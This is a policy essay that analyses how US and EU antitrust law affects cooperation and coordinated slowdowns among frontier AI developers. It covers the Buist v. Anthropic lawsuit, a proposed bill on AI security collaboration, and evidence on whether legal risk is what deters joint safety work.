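AI developers who agreed to pause would have the same incentive to cheat as members of a cartel. In 1964 the economist George Stigler explained that cartel members gain by cheating secretly, so they need ways to detect and discourage it. Each developer would therefore want a clear commitment from its rivals, notice when a model failed, proof that the others had stopped, and a penalty for any that hadn't. Felstead points out that these features would also prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were. Plaintiffs in cartel cases often have to infer an agreement from circumstantial evidence,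 but here they could use the contract and inspection reports as direct evidence.

Developers could try to avoid an agreement by making conditional promises in public. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. Legally, such a promise resembles an offer, and a rival that slows down in response may appear to have accepted it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, has taken action against companies for inviting competitors to collude, even when nobody accepted.

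OpenAI's charter raises a similar problem. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) argues that OpenAI could lawfully decide on its own to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that was close to success. But the charter also promises to assist that project, which would presumably have to agree to the help, so keeping the promise could create an agreement to limit output.

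Informal encouragement from officials would not remove the antitrust risk. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to support prices, although the companies said officials had known of the programme and approved. A statute ordering developers to stop at a certain level of capability would be different, because companies that obey a legal requirement are not conspiring.

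### Existing routes and their limits

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research ventures by the rule of reason. Members that notify the government of their venture also owe only actual damages if they lose an antitrust suit, instead of three times as much. In the example with 30 million subscribers, this limit on damages would reduce the expected cost from $10.8 million to $3.6 million, so a collaboration worth $5 million would become worthwhile.

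The act covers experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information, so it fits a joint programme on safety methods well. However, it expressly excludes agreements to restrict output and generally excludes agreements that limit members' other research, which is another reason not to bar companies from pursuing each other's approaches. It also works best for a formal project. Schnabel and Crane point out in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Just Security, August 2026) that engineers who discover an urgent threat may need to call their counterparts at another company long before anyone could draw up a contract.

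A company can also describe a planned collaboration to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. The answers often take months, and they don't prevent private plaintiffs or state attorneys general from suing. A letter would still be useful for an arrangement companies can plan in advance, such as yearly tests of each other's models.

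From 2000, the Justice Department and the FTC also had general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, with "safety zones" for arrangements they would not normally challenge. They withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, calling them out of date. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal.

The old guidelines would have given the largest AI developers little protection anyway. The main safety zone covered collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of the market, and a second zone, for research, required at least three other independent research efforts of comparable ability. A joint programme that included the four biggest developers might have met neither condition.

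On February 23, 2026, the two agencies opened an inquiry into replacement guidance (American Action Forum, *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges*). In the meantime, they told companies to consult the statutes and past cases. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, and several other groups asked the agencies to address AI safety and security specifically. Schnabel and Crane wrote in August that the agencies had still issued nothing on the subject.

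The Defense Production Act gives the government a more powerful option. It lets companies make voluntary agreements under official supervision and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment. A president who wanted AI companies to cooperate could in principle use it too, but would first have to find a threat to national defence or preparedness.

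Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, is more optimistic than Felstead. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that several existing routes give developers more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests. This is convincing for research and testing, but less convincing for a binding pause, which needs either the government's active help or a new law.

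### European law

Protection under American law wouldn't be enough for companies that also sell in Europe. The European Commission fined the German carmakers under Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which bans anti-competitive agreements. It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue.

European law gives companies a clearer way to justify an agreement. They must show that it improves products or promotes technical or economic progress, that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, that every restriction is necessary, and that plenty of competition remains. Joint research agreements are automatically exempt if they meet certain conditions. For competitors, these usually include a combined market share of no more than 25%, which the biggest AI developers might exceed.

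The EU's courts have also allowed some restrictions on competition that serve a legitimate public aim, such as rules for a profession or a sport. But in 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that this reasoning does not cover agreements whose object is to restrict competition. An agreement to pause development might fall into that category, so developers would be unwise to rely on this reasoning to defend one. As in the United States, sharing test methods should be fairly safe legally, but agreeing to stop developing products would not be.

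### The lawsuit over the slowdown

On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei proposed that developers coordinate their pace, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* accuse the companies of agreeing to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country, and they seek triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement.

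The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that all of them may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), they also don't claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake. They object only to rivals deciding together to slow down.

The plaintiffs' evidence consists almost entirely of public statements. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the same-day replies from Altman, Musk and Hassabis as acceptance. Their complaint describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The confirmation came from Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, who acknowledged that OpenAI had worked with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs also cite the July statement, in which employees acknowledged the pressure on companies not to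 slow down alone.

Amodei's essay said that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting work. The plaintiffs use the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's reply as evidence that they went ahead regardless. This could discourage companies from discussing the law openly, since even careful questions might later be used against them.

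The case has several weaknesses. Under a 2007 Supreme Court ruling, plaintiffs need facts that make an agreement plausible, and similar behaviour by rivals isn't enough on its own. Praising a proposal doesn't commit a company to carrying it out, and the public statements contain no date, limit or penalty. Companies that met for several weeks might have discussed tests or incidents instead of pace. The evidence against SpaceXAI looks weakest, because Lehane did not name it among the companies that had been working together.

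Subscribers would also find it hard to prove that they lost money, because they would have to show how much better Claude or ChatGPT would have been without the alleged agreement and put a price on the difference. The request for a court order is easier to support because it requires only a threat of harm. The plaintiffs could argue that Anthropic's later delay was part of carrying out the agreement, while the companies could reply that Anthropic's rivals announced no matching delay.

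News outlets had reported no ruling in the case by early December 2026. If the judge lets it proceed, the plaintiffs could demand internal emails and meeting notes, which would show much more clearly what the companies discussed. Even a weak case could therefore make lawyers at AI companies more cautious about future meetings.

### A bill to protect cooperation on AI security

Two months before the lawsuit, members of both parties had introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act in the House and Senate. It would give AI developers a defence against antitrust claims when they share information, help each other, or coordinate delays in developing or releasing AI. Schnabel and Crane list six kinds of risk that it covers:

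- theft or military use of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that seriously threatens national security, including copying a model by training on its answers
- help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons
- certain serious risks to critical infrastructure
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee AI or turn it off
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates any of these dangers
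- weaknesses that let someone gain unauthorised access to AI, if this creates one of these dangers or one of the four countries directs it

The companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and solely to reduce a covered risk. They would also need internal controls to limit other uses of the information they received. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before coordinating a delay. The department could ask a court to stop conduct that violated antitrust law, and a court could stop even a good-faith effort that was likely to make the danger worse.

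The bill would plausibly cover a pause that began because developers could no longer monitor their models. It would be less likely to cover a general speed limit with no link to a specific danger. The words "exclusive purpose" could leave either agreement open to challenge. A pause also saves the companies money, and stopping rivals from copying their models protects revenue as well as security. Plaintiffs would argue that the companies had a second purpose, much as the former students argued that the universities had broken the terms of their exemption.

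The bill builds on an earlier response to hacking. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyber threats. Some companies remained nervous, and 20 months later Congress put the protection into law. *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a summary of the new bill from Senator Schiff's office, argues that companies have no equivalent protection when they share information about threats involving AI.

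By late August the House bill had not moved beyond the Judiciary Committee, according to FastDemocracy's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). Supporters had also tried the annual defence bill, in which senators had secured a narrow exemption earlier in the year, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026). Opponents include Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, who said in September that there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate under an exemption, the Associated Press reports.

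### The argument over an exemption

Supporters of protection argue that uncertainty about the law prevents useful cooperation even when the cooperation is legal. Felstead opposes a general exemption and wants a narrow mechanism, with conditions that stop companies from using it as cover for ordinary collusion. Schnabel and Crane think new agency guidance would be a good first step but not enough, because it would not stop private lawsuits or suits under state law. They are advocates as well as analysts, since they developed an earlier proposal on the subject through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors.

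They give two examples of cooperation that would help the government but might be illegal. Several developers might each be willing to let officials examine a new model for longer than 30 days, but only if their rivals waited too. Developers might also agree to release their most capable models only to trusted customers at first, to make copying harder. Foreign developers need access to only one strong American model to copy its abilities, so a single company's restraint would achieve little. In both examples, the companies would agree to delay or limit sales.

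Opponents doubt the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao consider the request for an exemption a ruse. Ferguson has questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", business slang for creating barriers to competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

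A pause by the leading developers would be an odd way to keep out competitors, because it would give smaller companies time to catch up. Standards and licensing rules fit that accusation better, since complying with them can cost more than a new company can afford. A pause could still benefit the leaders by letting them all spend less on training without losing ground to each other. The companies may be both sincere and self-interested, so it would be more useful to ask which terms would prevent abuse than to guess at their motives.

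The two sides are also partly discussing different proposals. Law360 describes companies seeking a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, while the bill would protect only conduct aimed at the six listed risks, so someone could oppose the broad exemption and still support the bill.

Asking for both regulation and an exemption can be consistent. A law that limited every developer's pace would make a private agreement unnecessary, but Congress could take years to pass that law. An exemption that expired when the law took effect would partly address Ferguson's doubt.

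Almost none of the antitrust experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November wanted Congress to write a special exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One suggested prompt replies to requests for business review letters, and warned that industries have often used safety to justify standards that harmed competition. Another preferred guidance because officials can easily change it as the technology changes. A third would leave pacing to regulation because, in that expert's view, major developers have shown they don't put safety first. The Chamber is a business lobby and did not name the experts, so their answers are useful as arguments but not as a measure of professional opinion.

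One of the experts objected to weighing safety against competition at all. The expert argued that *Professional Engineers* may prohibit it, and that officials who accepted one social goal as an excuse would soon be asked to accept many others. This is a serious argument against asking judges or antitrust agencies to approve a pause, but a much weaker one against a decision by Congress, which is free to value safety above competition and has passed exemptions for other purposes.

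Guidance therefore seems sufficient for sharing information about incidents, testing models and doing joint research, which are probably legal already. It would do little for a binding pause, because the main obstacle is the law itself, not uncertainty about it. Congress would have to either permit developers to agree on a pause or order one. An order would bind even developers that refused to join an agreement, and elected officials would be responsible for it. Permission would be quicker to use and easier to adjust, but it would let private companies decide how much competition the public gets. If Congress permitted agreements, it could at least add the protections that the carmakers' 1969 settlement suggests.

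### How much is the law to blame?

The best evidence that antitrust law prevents cooperation is testimony from Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum. Schnabel and Crane report that he said the Forum's members had to take "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, which means copying a model by training another on its answers. Because of antitrust concerns, they had not discussed how to counter it. He also said that such copying had helped cut the American lead over foreign models from 12–18 months to 4–6 months.

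This is a good test because rivalry can't easily explain the silence. All the members lose business to copiers and would gain from a joint response. The Forum's members want legal protection, which gives Meserole a reason to emphasise the problem. But his account that the talks stopped short of countermeasures fits earlier news reports that three of the companies were sharing information to detect copying.

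Other evidence is weaker than it first appears. Felstead suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have tested only each other's public models in 2025 because they feared regulators. The International Center for Law & Economics repeats this suggestion in its comment to the agencies, but it cites Felstead's article, so it isn't independent evidence. Companies also have a commercial reason not to show rivals their unreleased models. Schnabel and Crane say that employees often blame their companies' lawyers in private conversations. Those employees may be right, but legal risk is also a convenient excuse for a company that doesn't want to cooperate.

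Much of the missing cooperation would be legal today. Antitrust law doesn't stop a developer from publishing a safety method, describing a failed experiment or admitting to an accident. Companies hold back because disclosure takes time, helps competitors or invites other kinds of lawsuit. Antitrust law also can't explain why SpaceXAI stayed out of the Frontier Model Forum, since its rivals joined under the same rules. Schnabel and Crane consider fear of antitrust law a central cause of the lack of cooperation, but they concede that competition and personal rivalries may also limit it.

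Antitrust law and developers' own reluctance probably both help explain why they haven't agreed to slow down. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking developers to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. It attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but no developer paused. Each could lawfully have paused alone, but none could be confident that the others would follow. An exemption would allow the promises and inspections that could give developers this confidence, but it wouldn't make them want to sign an agreement.

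The 2015 cybersecurity law also suggests that an exemption would have only a modest effect. The law protected companies that shared information about threats, yet few contributed to the government's automated system for exchanging it. The protection may still have helped, since companies did share through other channels, but it didn't overcome their reluctance by itself.

The companies could provide better evidence of whether antitrust law is stopping them from cooperating, without waiting for Congress. They could publicly ask the Justice Department for a business review letter on a specific plan, such as testing each other's models before release. An objection would show that the law was an obstacle. If the department approved the plan and the companies still didn't go ahead, outsiders could reasonably conclude that rivalry was stopping them.
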